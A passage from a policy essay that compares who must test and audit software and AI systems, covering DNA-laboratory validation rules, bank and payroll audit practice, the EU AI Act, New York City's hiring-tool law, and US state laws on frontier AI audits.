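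Payment is less of a concern with METR and Transluce than it was in Gujarat. METR took no money from Anthropic, although it received free use of the company's models, mostly for data analysis. Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. But access can have the same effect as a fee. An evaluator whose reputation and research depend on access to a company could be harmed if the company ends the arrangement, and Anthropic and OpenAI both entered into theirs voluntarily. Gyges has the stronger argument on this point. The October terms removed Anthropic's veto over what METR publishes, but METR cannot insist on staying because the arrangement is voluntary. A law that guaranteed qualified evaluators access would protect METR better than a promise of independence.

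The relationship between OpenAI and Goodfire is more troubling. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of Goodfire's findings and will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may be very useful, but if OpenAI controls it, Goodfire is a first party in ISO/IEC's terms. It is unclear whether OpenAI has that much control, so Goodfire's findings deserve more caution than those of an assessor whose main task is to report to the public.

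### Who audits the auditors

Somebody also has to check the outside auditor. In Gujarat, re-checks gave auditors a reason to expect that false reports would be exposed. If each false report has a one-in-five chance of a re-check that would reveal the fraud, an auditor who falsifies *n* reports has a 1 − 0.8^n chance of being caught at least once. Gujarat allowed each audit team up to 15 plants a year, so a team that falsified all 15 reports would have a more than 96% chance of being caught.

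Frontier AI companies commission few audits. An evaluator that does two a year would have only a 36% chance of having either re-checked. A second organisation should therefore examine part of every audit. It might repeat a randomly chosen share of the analyses from the original data and read the unredacted evidence for the most important conclusions. It should not depend on the same company for access, or it would have the same reason to be lenient.

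Two auditors can disagree without either being biased. The range of results from METR's benchmark analysis shows how much can depend on defensible choices. Still, two estimates with an explanation of why they differ would help a reader more than one estimate whose basis the company has redacted.

Several organisations have proposed or begun more general oversight of AI auditors. Manheim and colleagues want standing boards to develop and update the standards that auditors follow. Transluce will document its working conditions at OpenAI according to AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, so that readers can compare them with those of other audits. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test specific safety claims by developers. A second auditor could then test the same claim, which is much easier than judging whether a general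 review was thorough.

None of these proposals gives anyone the power to remove a poor auditor. The Gujarat regulator could withdraw an auditor's certification even before the experiment, yet 29% of audits under the old system contained a false reading. The threat of losing certification became credible only when somebody regularly repeated the auditors' measurements.

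## Rules that say who must test: laboratories, banks and accountants

Standard 018 does not specify whether a developer may run a laboratory's internal validation. Other fields have dealt with this question for longer, because hospitals, banks and employers have always used products and services made by others. Most of their rules let an organisation use some evidence from its supplier but require it to do certain work itself.

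### The FBI's standards for DNA laboratories

Federal law requires every DNA laboratory that receives federal grants or takes part in the national DNA database to comply with the FBI's quality standards, according to guidance that took effect with the revised standards in July 2025 (FBI, 2025). The guidance covers the standards for both casework and databasing.

In Standard 8.1.2 of the databasing edition, the FBI writes that internal validation studies "shall be conducted by each laboratory". The guidance for both editions has similar wording: "the laboratory must perform internal validation studies". Unlike the clauses on experiments in Standard 018, these sentences specify who must do the work.

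However, these rules concern DNA methods in general. Standard 8.5, which covers software, requires new interpretation software to undergo "internal validation specific to the laboratory's intended use", but does not specify who must perform it. The FBI's guidance on this provision allows people outside the DNA section to do the testing, and gives "contracted validation studies" as an example. The laboratory's technical leader must then review and approve the documents. The guidance does not specify whether the contractor may be the developer, and Standard 8 of the databasing edition does not prohibit it.

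A strict assessor could still object because the FBI defines internal validation as test data gathered "within the laboratory", a phrase also used in Standard 018, and gives the standards precedence over the guidance. If the program is part of a new DNA method, the rule that each laboratory conducts its own studies should prevail. A lenient assessor could answer that the contractor's study becomes the laboratory's own once the technical leader approves it. The FBI standards therefore make it harder to defend handing the whole study to a developer, but do not clearly prohibit it.

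They are stricter about who gives approval. In the databasing edition, the technical leader must be a full-time employee with a master's degree, coursework in statistics or population genetics, and three years' experience as a DNA analyst. A contract employee cannot hold the post. A laboratory may therefore be able to pay an outsider to do the testing, but not to approve it.

The databasing edition also requires a laboratory to use software "within the limitations established during the internal validation", and the guidance gives a maximum number of contributors as an example. This makes the operational range binding. The laboratory should use the developer's own limits only as a starting point for deciding what boundaries to test.

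The FBI sets fewer rules for the developer's studies of software. For a new test kit or instrument, a laboratory may rely on developmental validation by the manufacturer or another laboratory if the source material is available. Published papers are preferable, but conference presentations and other laboratories' summaries are acceptable. Standard 8.5 in the databasing edition has no equivalent requirement for developmental validation of software. SWGDAM (2026), the working group that recommends changes to the FBI standards, includes one in its new validation guidelines. The effective date was still blank in the version it posted. The guidelines would let a laboratory rely on another laboratory's published developmental study, but the laboratory itself "shall conduct internal validation studies".

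### Sharing a validation between sites

The AAFS Standards Board declined to say whether one site may use another's internal validation. The FBI lets laboratories in the same system share most validation studies, but requires each site to do its own tests of precision, sensitivity and contamination. A laboratory that moves to a new building must repeat these three tests, even if it keeps the same staff and instruments.

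For software, each site needs only its own reliability testing, which checks that the program runs properly on that site's computers and network. The mixture studies and the estimates of how many people contributed to each sample can come from elsewhere in the system, so the local duties cover equipment better than judgement.

The FBI deals with judgement mainly through rules about staff. Under the databasing edition, a laboratory must train and assess analysts before they use new interpretation software, and analysts take external proficiency tests twice a year. These tests should catch an analyst who is not competent, but passing two a year gives little information about how often a site's analysts undercount the contributors to a four-person mixture. New York's laboratory needed dozens of samples to measure that rate.

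### External audits under the FBI standards

Someone from outside the laboratory must also look at the validation. The FBI requires an audit every year, and at least every second year the auditors must come from a "second agency", which it defines as external to and independent of the laboratory. ISO/IEC would normally call this a third party. At least one member of the audit team must be, or have been, an analyst qualified in the technology the laboratory uses.

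The auditors evaluate each validation study once, unless it fails a requirement. In that case, they do not approve it, and a later external team must examine it again. This is a check on a technical leader who approves poor work, but it comes late. The leader's approval is enough to start casework, so a laboratory could use a program for up to about two years before an outsider reads the study.

The FBI's definition requires an auditor to be independent of the laboratory but not of the developer. An auditor from a neighbouring laboratory that uses the same program may know what to look for, or may overlook the same problems as the laboratory being audited.

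### Where the FBI spells out the terms of reliance

The FBI is much more specific about relying on outside companies for other kinds of work. Public laboratories sometimes send samples to a private "vendor laboratory" and enter the resulting profiles in the national database. Under Standard 17 of the databasing edition, the vendor needs accreditation and must follow the FBI's standards. The public laboratory has its own list of duties:

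- Its technical leader approves the technical terms before the contract is awarded.
- A qualified person visits the vendor before work starts, and every year if the contract lasts longer than a year.
- The laboratory retests a random selection of samples and includes quality-control samples.
- A qualified employee checks the DNA profiles against the underlying data.

The random retests resemble the re-checks of pollution audits in Gujarat. The guidance on contracted software validation includes no similar re-check. Yet a mistake in a validation could affect every later case, whereas a mistake in one profile affects only the cases in which that profile matters.

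Rapid DNA machines, which turn a swab into a profile automatically, are a second example. If the complete system has national database approval, a laboratory only needs to check its performance before first use and after events such as a repair or software update. If an analyst, rather than the approved software, interprets the machine's output, the laboratory must validate the process. The machine's chemistry may be the same in both cases, but in the second the result depends on an analyst whose work the approval did not cover.

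### The UK Regulator's division of duties

The Forensic Science Regulator sets quality requirements for forensic science in England and Wales. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Software validation for DNA mixture interpretation* divides the work on a purchased program between the supplier and the forensic unit, the UK term for an organisation such as a crime laboratory:

| Task | Supplier | Forensic unit |
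|---|---|---|
| Define requirements, assess risks and set acceptance criteria | Yes | Yes |
| Validate the statistical model | Yes | No |
| Develop the software and test its functions | Yes | No |
| Test the complete process in which staff will use the software | No | Yes |
| Write a report, keep the records and sign a statement of completion | Yes | Yes |
| Plan training and introduction into casework | No | Yes |

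The first row deals with the lack of advance criteria in the US validation reports. Both the supplier and the forensic unit must set specific, measurable criteria before testing.

The unit may rely on the supplier's evidence if it is "relevant, available and adequate". A short audit summary would probably not be enough, because the Regulator also wants a library of validation documents, ideally with the underlying data, and wants the unit to keep copies of any published work it relies on. Someone other than the supplier should have examined the statistical model, through either peer review or a confidential review by an outside expert. The supplier may commission that expert, so the review could still be a first-party assessment in ISO/IEC's terms if the supplier controls it.

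The unit must still show that it can use the method correctly "with their own staff using their own equipment". The Regulator calls this showing that the method works "in your hands". It does not expressly forbid a supplier to run the unit's study, but a study by the supplier's staff could not show this. This seems better than a simple ban, because a supplier can still help with the calculations.

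The Regulator's list of minimum local tests requires less than that principle does. The unit should examine what happens when an analyst assumes too many or too few contributors, but the list does not include measuring how often its analysts make either mistake. The Regulator treats poor estimates as a risk to manage through training, competency assessment and a second scientist who independently corroborates the result. A second scientist may catch careless mistakes, but both scientists may miss a contributor who is barely visible in the data.

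The guidance refers to the Regulator's older codes, which a statutory code has since replaced. The second version of that code, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2025), was due to take effect on 2 October 2025, according to *Forensic Science Regulator Code of Practice*, a bulletin from UKAS, the national accreditation body. The Regulator's *Methods employing rapid DNA devices*, which is separate guidance on automated machines, follows the same approach as the software guidance. Manufacturers should understand what their customers have to demonstrate, but forensic units should provide the evidence that the method is valid for their specific use.

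### The international recommendations

The first nine of Coble and colleagues' 2016 recommendations are mostly for developers, and the next six are for laboratories. A laboratory should write a validation plan before it starts and test samples at least as complex as those it expects in casework. It should compare the results with those of any previous method and use the validation results to write its operating procedures.

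Under the training recommendations, if the software needs an analyst to assign the number of contributors, the laboratory should treat that as a separate skill and specify what the analyst must learn and what counts as a pass. A laboratory could combine this examination with its validation by giving its analysts the same mixtures and recording every estimate.

Like the FBI, Coble and colleagues leave open whether a developer may run an outsourced internal validation. A laboratory that wanted the developer to run one could find some support in both documents, but much less in the UK guidance.

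### Clinical laboratories and tests that a regulator has cleared

In the US, how much testing a clinical laboratory must do itself depends on whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the manufacturer's claims. This requirement comes from regulations under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments, a 1988 law.

A hospital laboratory that buys an FDA-cleared blood-glucose test, and uses it exactly as the manufacturer intended, must still verify the test before reporting patients' results. For this verification, the laboratory must show that it can match the manufacturer's figures for accuracy, precision and the range of values the test can report, and check that the manufacturer's "normal" values suit its own patients.

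If the laboratory wants to use the same test on a fluid the FDA has not cleared it for, such as fluid from around the lungs, it can no longer rely on the manufacturer's figures. It has to establish the test's performance itself, including the smallest amount the test can detect and which other substances interfere with it. The same applies to a test the laboratory has invented. This larger task is usually called validation.

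ISO/IEC 17025 makes a similar distinction. It defines validation, as quoted by the Forensic Science Regulator, as verification against requirements that "are adequate for an intended use". When the FDA has already examined the manufacturer's claims for a use, the laboratory can focus on whether it achieves the same performance.

No US agency clears DNA-interpretation software in this way. A crime laboratory that ran a short verification and took everything else from the developer would be relying on a review that nobody had done. Even the clinical rule requires a laboratory to do some local work.

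### Commercial software under ISO/IEC 17025

A note to ISO/IEC 17025's clause on information management systems allows laboratories to regard commercial off-the-shelf software as sufficiently validated if it is in general use and they use it within the range for which it was designed. Dozens of US laboratories use STRmix, so a laboratory that wanted to do less testing might argue that the note covers it.

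That would read too much into the note, which concerns systems that collect, process, store and report a laboratory's data. The clause still requires the laboratory to validate changes to the software's configuration. Elsewhere the standard requires a laboratory to verify that it can perform a method properly before introducing it. The Regulator also points out that ISO/IEC 17025 counts software as equipment when it can influence results, but gives little guidance on how to validate it.

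The FBI makes a more useful distinction between an ordinary spreadsheet program, which a laboratory does not have to validate, and a tool the laboratory builds in that program to interpret DNA data or calculate statistics, which it must validate. Millions of people use the spreadsheet program and would notice if it added numbers incorrectly, but hardly anyone outside the laboratory would notice a wrong formula in the tool.

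### Banks and models from vendors

Banks buy models that estimate, for example, how likely a borrower is to default. In 2011 two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance on such models, called SR 11-7. They expected a bank to apply the same principles to a vendor's model as to its own, with some changes to the process.

The vendor was to supply test results and evidence about the model's design and intended use. The bank then had to decide whether the model suited its own products and customers, justify any adjustments, and compare the model's predictions with what later happened. Vendors often keep their code secret, and in those cases the regulators expected a bank to rely more on benchmarking, which means comparing the model with alternatives, and on changing the inputs to see whether the outputs respond sensibly. A DNA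 laboratory could do both without the source code.

To guard against users' own wish for a model to pass, SR 11-7 also called for validation to involve people who neither built nor used the model and had no stake in its approval. A crime laboratory with six DNA analysts probably cannot maintain a separate team for this, as a large bank can, but it could ask someone who did not choose the program to set the acceptance criteria and judge the results.

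The regulators let banks hire outsiders to help with validation, on conditions that the FBI's guidance on contracted studies does not include. The bank had to define the work in writing, and someone at the bank had to be able to understand the results, confirm that the contractor had finished the agreed work and follow up on any problems. The requirement that validators have no stake in the outcome counts strongly against a developer validating its own model, although the conditions on hiring outsiders would not prevent it.

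### Accountants and reports on service providers

Financial auditors have the most developed system for relying on someone else's audit. Suppose a company pays another firm to run its payroll. Wages are a large part of the company's accounts, so its auditor needs to know whether the payroll firm calculates them correctly. If every client sent its own auditor, the payroll firm might have to answer the same questions hundreds of times a year.

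Instead, the payroll firm hires an independent accountant to examine its controls, the procedures that prevent or detect errors. In the United States, the resulting report is called a SOC 1 report. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months to a year, and lists the accountant's tests and any failures, which a summary giving only the overall result would leave out.

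The report also describes controls that clients must operate themselves, known as complementary user entity controls. The payroll firm can multiply hours by wages correctly, but it cannot know that an employee left last month or that a manager entered the wrong wage. The report may therefore state that the payroll firm's controls achieve their purpose only if each client checks its list of employees and approves changes in pay.

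Before relying on the report, the client's auditor has to consider whether the other accountant is competent and independent, whether the report covers the right service and period, and whether the client operates the controls assigned to it. If the client never checks its list of employees, even a flawless report on the payroll firm gives little assurance about the wages in the client's accounts.

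The number of contributors to a DNA mixture is an input, like the list of employees. The developer's program may process the number correctly or incorrectly, but only the laboratory can control whether the number itself is right.

The payroll firm chooses and pays the accountant who examines it, as the factories in Gujarat did with their auditors. Accountants work under professional rules and can lose their licences, but they still have an incentive to please the client.

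### When the rules permit reliance

The table shows who has checked the supplier under each of these arrangements, and what the user still has to do.

| What the user takes from a supplier | Independent check on the supplier | Work left to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Approved Rapid DNA system | Approval for the national DNA database | Performance checks |
| Profiles from a vendor laboratory | Accreditation | Visits, random retests and a review of the profiles |
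| FDA-cleared clinical test | FDA review | Matching the manufacturer's performance; checking normal values |
| Payroll service | Outside accountant's report | The controls listed in the report |
| DNA software under the UK guidance | Peer review or an outside expert | A study with the unit's own staff and equipment |
| DNA software under the FBI standards | None required in Standard 8.5 of the databasing edition | Internal validation, which a contractor may help to carry out |
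| Bank model under SR 11-7 | None required | Validation by people with no stake in the model |

In the first four rows, someone independent has examined the supplier, and the user has a definite list of duties left. The user has the least to do when the approved product leaves little room for human judgement, as with the Rapid DNA system. SR 11-7 did not require an outside check on the vendor, so regulators expected the bank to examine the vendor's model almost as thoroughly as one of its own.

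The FBI's treatment of DNA software fits neither approach well. Standard 8.5 requires no independent review of the developer, but the guidance allows the laboratory to contract out its own testing. An external audit every two years partly makes up for the lack of required independent review, because an outsider will eventually read the study.

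## How AI laws and AI standards divide audit duties

The FBI can address its rules to crime laboratories, and bank supervisors can address theirs to banks. But general rules for AI have to cover a start-up that trains a model, a hospital that buys it and a bank that buys and retrains it. The main international standard largely leaves these organisations to divide audit duties among themselves. Legislators more often assign a duty to a particular party, though it can still be easy to avoid.

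### ISO/IEC 42001 and "the organization"

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies and procedures an organisation uses to control its work with AI. Its requirements are addressed to "the organization", so the grammatical problem in Standard 018 hardly arises. But "the organization" is any body that has decided to follow the standard, whether it develops, provides or uses AI, and each one has to determine its own role.

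Suppose the developer of a DNA program and a crime laboratory both adopt the standard. One of its controls is to define and document how to verify and validate an AI system. The developer could apply this to its code, and the laboratory to its analysts' use of the program. Another control is to allocate responsibilities between the organisation and its suppliers, customers and other parties. The developer and the laboratory therefore have to agree on who tests what, but the standard doesn't specify how to divide the testing. One laboratory could do all its own local testing and another could assign most of it to the developer, and both might conform. An organisation may also leave out a control if it justifies the omission in writing.

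The standard requires internal audits at planned intervals, by auditors chosen to keep the process objective and impartial. They examine the management system, including whether the laboratory has a procedure for validating software and follows it. This is closer to an FBI inspection than to a test of the software on DNA mixtures. The same limit applies to the certificates that outside bodies issue under ISO/IEC 42001. A developer's certificate is evidence of orderly management, and a laboratory would be wrong to read it as evidence of a low error rate.

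### The NIST framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It consists largely of outcomes for organisations to aim at. One is to demonstrate that the system is valid and reliable, and to record how far the results generalise. Another is to measure performance under conditions similar to those of actual use. Both would be useful to a crime laboratory or a hospital, but NIST doesn't say whether the developer or the deployer is responsible for them.

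NIST is a little more specific about who should do the assessing. It says regular assessments should involve internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, independent assessors, or both. A developer could satisfy this with staff from another team, which resembles the "internal" arrangement in IEEE 1012. A deployer could use its own employees, since they didn't build the system. NIST also lets the organisation decide, based on its risk tolerance, when to consult outside experts and the people the system affects.

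Elsewhere in the framework, NIST calls it good practice to separate the people who build and use a model from those who verify and validate it. US bank supervisors gave similar guidance in SR 11-7. A laboratory's analysts could still help test their software, as long as someone else judged the results.

### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines its actors much more precisely. A "provider", roughly the developer, develops a system or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring, school admissions, credit scoring and several kinds of police work.

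Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which establishes whether the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Sometimes this involves a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved for the task. The 2024 text divides the work as follows:

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
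|---|---|
| Biometric system, such as remote face recognition, that fully follows official European standards | The provider, or a notified body if the provider prefers |
| Biometric system for which no such standards exist, or that follows them only in part | A notified body |
| Systems for the other listed uses, including hiring, education, credit and policing | The provider |
| AI in a product that already needs outside assessment, such as many medical devices | Usually a notified body, under the law for that product |

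When a biometric system that requires outside assessment is meant for the police or immigration authorities, a public regulator takes the notified body's place.

For most of the listed uses, the developer assesses its own system. It checks its quality management, examines its technical documents against the Act's requirements and confirms that it designed the system as those documents describe. It then signs a declaration of conformity. ISO/IEC would call this first-party work. A DNA program might also be assessed this way, because the Act lists AI that helps police or prosecutors evaluate the reliability of evidence. But it is uncertain whether calculating a likelihood ratio counts as evaluating reliability, or whether such a program counts as AI under the Act.

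Legislators relied on providers partly for practical reasons. They noted that professional certifiers had experience with product safety but little with the other risks of AI, and so limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". The European Commission can later extend it to the other listed uses, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies. This is a reasonable response to a shortage of auditors, but it lets developers assess their own systems in some cases where the people affected, such as rejected job applicants, will rarely know that the software was at fault.

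### What European deployers must do

A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign human oversight to competent people, monitor the system and report serious problems. If it controls the input data, it must also ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. That duty resembles the division of work in payroll audits, where the client is responsible for its list of employees.

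The provider has to state the system's accuracy in the instructions, along with circumstances that could affect it, so the deployer receives something like an audit summary. But the Act doesn't expressly require a deployer, such as a hospital or an employer, to measure the error rate on its own patients or applicants before it starts using the system. Careful monitoring may reveal a higher error rate than the provider stated, but only after the system has affected people.

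Public bodies, private providers of public services and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. The assessment must describe who the system could harm, how staff will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong. In similar cases the deployer may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider, but the Act doesn't define "similar". Two city welfare offices might use identical software for the same purpose and still have very different applicants and staff, so this permission could let the provider do much of the assessment that the Act assigns to the deployer.

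A deployer becomes a provider, responsible for the full conformity assessment, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, an employer that adapts a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants would have to assess the resulting system as if it had built it. The original provider must cooperate and supply information, unless it has clearly ruled out such a change.

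Adjusting a model locally doesn't always count as a substantial modification. The definition covers changes that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affect compliance or alter the system's purpose. The US hospitals that adjusted Epic's sepsis model with their own records were following the developer's design, so a European hospital doing the same might well remain a deployer. This seems sensible, since hospitals would be discouraged from calibrating a model if doing so made them providers. But it also means that a model can change in each hospital without a new conformity assessment.

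None of these duties applies yet. The EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new starting date for the listed high-risk uses as 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For at least another year, there will therefore be no record of how well providers assess themselves under the Act.

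### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City has required outside audits of hiring software since July 2023, when it began to enforce Local Law 144. The law covers automated employment decision tools, which score or classify job candidates or employees being considered for promotion. An employer or employment agency may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer or agency must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

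The duty falls on the employer, as the deployer. Under the city's rules, the auditor can't have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, can't work for the employer or the vendor during the audit, and can't have a material financial interest in either, apart from an ordinary fee for the audit. The city's consumer protection department, which enforces the law, also lets the vendor commission the audit and share the results with its customers, although each employer must still make sure the audit took place. Vendors often do this, which saves dozens of employers from paying for the same calculations but means that the vendor hires the auditor of its own product.

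The main measure is the impact ratio. To calculate it, the auditor divides the selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic group by the rate for the group the tool selects most often. If a tool selects half the men and 40% of the women, the ratio for women is 0.8. For tools that only give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a very low one and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

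An employer that already uses the tool may rely on an audit with pooled data from several employers, provided it has given the auditor its own data. An employer that has never used the tool may rely on other employers' data alone. Pooling raises the same problem as the DNA developer's overall error rate. In this invented example, two employers use the same tool:

| Employer | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
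|---|---|---|---|
| A | 450 of 900 | 432 of 900 | 0.96 |
| B | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Both together | 500 of 1,000 | 462 of 1,000 | 0.92 |

Employer B could publish the pooled ratio of 0.92 even though its own is 0.60. The difference might come from B's applicants, the jobs it advertises or the way it set up the tool. Even a competent, independent auditor could produce a figure from which B's applicants learn very little.

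Missing data can also distort the ratios. Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and the auditor reports how many there are but leaves them out of the calculation. Knowing that an audit exists isn't enough to detect such problems, so it is useful to study the published bias audits, as Gerchick and colleagues did in *Auditing the Audits* (2025).

### Evidence on compliance

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

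The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some might not use such a tool, and others may have decided that theirs falls outside the definition. The city counts a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means roughly that the tool's output outweighs every other criterion or can overrule people's conclusions. An employer whose recruiters consider the score alongside other information can plausibly say that the law doesn't apply. Outsiders can't check this because they don't know how the recruiters use the score. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an employer without an audit may be either obeying the law or ignoring it.

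Groves and colleagues (2024) came to a harsher conclusion in *Auditing Work*, that the law had failed to create an effective audit system. They interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in the city's audits. Lobbying had narrowed the definition of covered tools until most companies considered theirs exempt, and auditors struggled to get data from both employers and vendors. Interviewees also disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Sixteen interviews can't establish how common each problem is, but the account of the definition fits what the student investigators found.

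Access is a problem partly because the law places the audit duty on the employer, while the vendor may hold the data and the only detailed knowledge of the tool. A large employer can make cooperation a condition of its contract, but a small one may have to accept whatever audit the vendor offers.

Enforcement was weak as well. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city department's work. The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied heavily on complaints but had received only two in about two years. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and three quarters of the calls never reached the department.

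Candidates can't easily complain about software they don't know an employer has used. The 17 cases are only potential violations, since the comptroller also couldn't settle every question about what the law covers. Even so, the gap between one and 17 suggests that the department didn't check very thoroughly.

Local Law 144 is much clearer than Standard 018 about who must act and how independent the auditor must be. Its weakness is that employers decide whether the duty applies to them. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring employers to register all the scoring software they use and give written reasons for treating any tool as exempt. Inspectors could then check those reasons, rather than seeing only that an employer has published no audit.

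### Colorado's split between developers and deployers

Colorado tried to give duties to both developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems. Its 2024 AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, required both to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by algorithms. Developers had to give deployers the documentation needed for an impact assessment, which the deployer or its contractor then had to complete every year. This was close to the UK Regulator's approach to DNA software, in which the developer supplies evidence and the user applies it to local circumstances. However, Colorado's impact assessment didn't necessarily include new tests.

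The act never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, which removes the duty of care from developers and deployers (Ropes & Gray, 2026). The new law also drops the annual impact assessments but keeps duties on transparency, disclosure and record-keeping, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. It will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

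Colorado's new AI law assigns responsibility mainly after something has gone wrong. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, the old law imposed joint and several liability, so an injured person could recover the full amount from either the developer or the deployer. The new law uses comparative fault, so each is responsible for its own share, and a developer is liable only for uses it intended, marketed or agreed to by contract. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), neither can use a contract to shift responsibility for discrimination claims to the other.

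These rules could still encourage testing, because a deployer that uses a tool for something the developer never intended may have to answer for the consequences alone. But the incentive is weak if the harm is unlikely to be discovered. The 2024 law would have required a yearly document for each system even if no one had complained, while a deployer that skips testing under the 2026 law may never have to explain why.

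Goodwin expects businesses to use AI governance frameworks and standards to show that they have taken reasonable care. But neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the NIST framework specifies how developers and deployers should divide testing between them.

### Whether the duty belongs with the developer or the deployer

The disagreement behind these laws predates them all. In 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, asked the public how to make AI accountable. It summarised the answers in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024).

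The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wanted regulators to focus on operators, its word for deployers, because they "make the most important decisions about how their algorithms impact society". A bank decides whether a score leads to a second review of a loan application or to a rejection, and a hospital chooses the level at which a sepsis alert goes off. A developer can't test every such decision in advance, and customers sometimes use its product in ways it didn't foresee. Placing duties on deployers also lets developers publish general tools without being responsible for every use.

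Others gave reasons to start with developers, who make the early design decisions, know things about the system that nobody else does and may be best placed to manage certain risks. ARC, an AI safety organisation, argued that testers should try to misuse a system as well as test whether it is dangerous when used as intended, and that they should be able to retrain it while trying to misuse it. Few deployers have the skill for this work, and those that receive a model only through a website or a programming interface may lack the access. Deployers also far outnumber developers, so if the duty falls only on deployers, many of them will pay to find the same fault.

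The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, pointed out that tests run by either side before release may miss how a system behaves once people use it in a particular setting. NTIA concluded that developers and deployers must share responsibility, with developers passing on information about intended uses and deployers reporting back on actual effects.

"Shared responsibility" can become another requirement without a named actor. The stronger arguments on each side concern different risks. Whether a hiring tool disadvantages women at one company depends heavily on that company's applicants and on how its recruiters use the score, so the employer has to help measure it. Whether a model can explain how to make a biological weapon depends mostly on its training and safeguards, so asking thousands of business customers to test for that would be wasteful and probably dangerous.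 This second kind of risk dominates the debate over frontier AI, so legislators in that area have put most duties on developers and argued about whether outsiders should check them.

### State laws on frontier AI

Illinois appears to be the only US state that has enacted a requirement for outside audits of frontier AI developers. California and New York considered the idea and left it out of their laws:

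| Jurisdiction | Status in early December 2026 | What outsiders must do |
|---|---|---|
| California | In force | No required audit |
| New York | Enacted, effective 1 January 2027 | No required audit |
| Illinois | Enacted, audits from 1 January 2028 | Audit compliance every year |
| Massachusetts | Senate proposal under negotiation | Test the most capable models |
| Virginia | Study enacted | Nothing yet; officials must assess a system of independent verification organisations |
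| United States | Discussion draft in Congress | Audit large developers under a federal licence |

Large developers in California and New York must disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but they can comply by disclosing that none were involved. New York's legislature originally passed a bill requiring an annual independent audit. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how amendments removed this requirement as the state aligned its law with California's. California's policy working group had recommended third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

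The Illinois law is the only state law on frontier models that requires a third-party audit. In July, DLA Piper (2026) called it the only AI law in the country with such a requirement, but New York City's rule on hiring software has one too.

### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit rule to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. Each company must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. From 2028, it must also hire a third party to audit its compliance every year.

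The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the results. The auditor must be competent in the field and have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the company's published documents. The company may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

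These safeguards rule out the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. Under Gujarat's old system, factories picked their own auditors, but no audit firm could work at the same plant for more than three consecutive years. The Illinois audit provisions have no such limit and no random re-checks.

The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law's requirements, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Those requirements include following the company's published framework, so *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) observes that the company is largely measured against commitments it wrote itself. The company also defines the thresholds at which a model's abilities become a potential catastrophic risk. A company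 with vague thresholds might pass more easily than one with exact thresholds, much as a crime laboratory can't fail its own validation if it has no acceptance criteria.

The law doesn't require the auditor to run any tests on a model. An auditor could confirm that the company ran every test it promised without checking whether those tests were any good. Such an audit would still be useful, because readers now often have only the company's word that it follows its framework.

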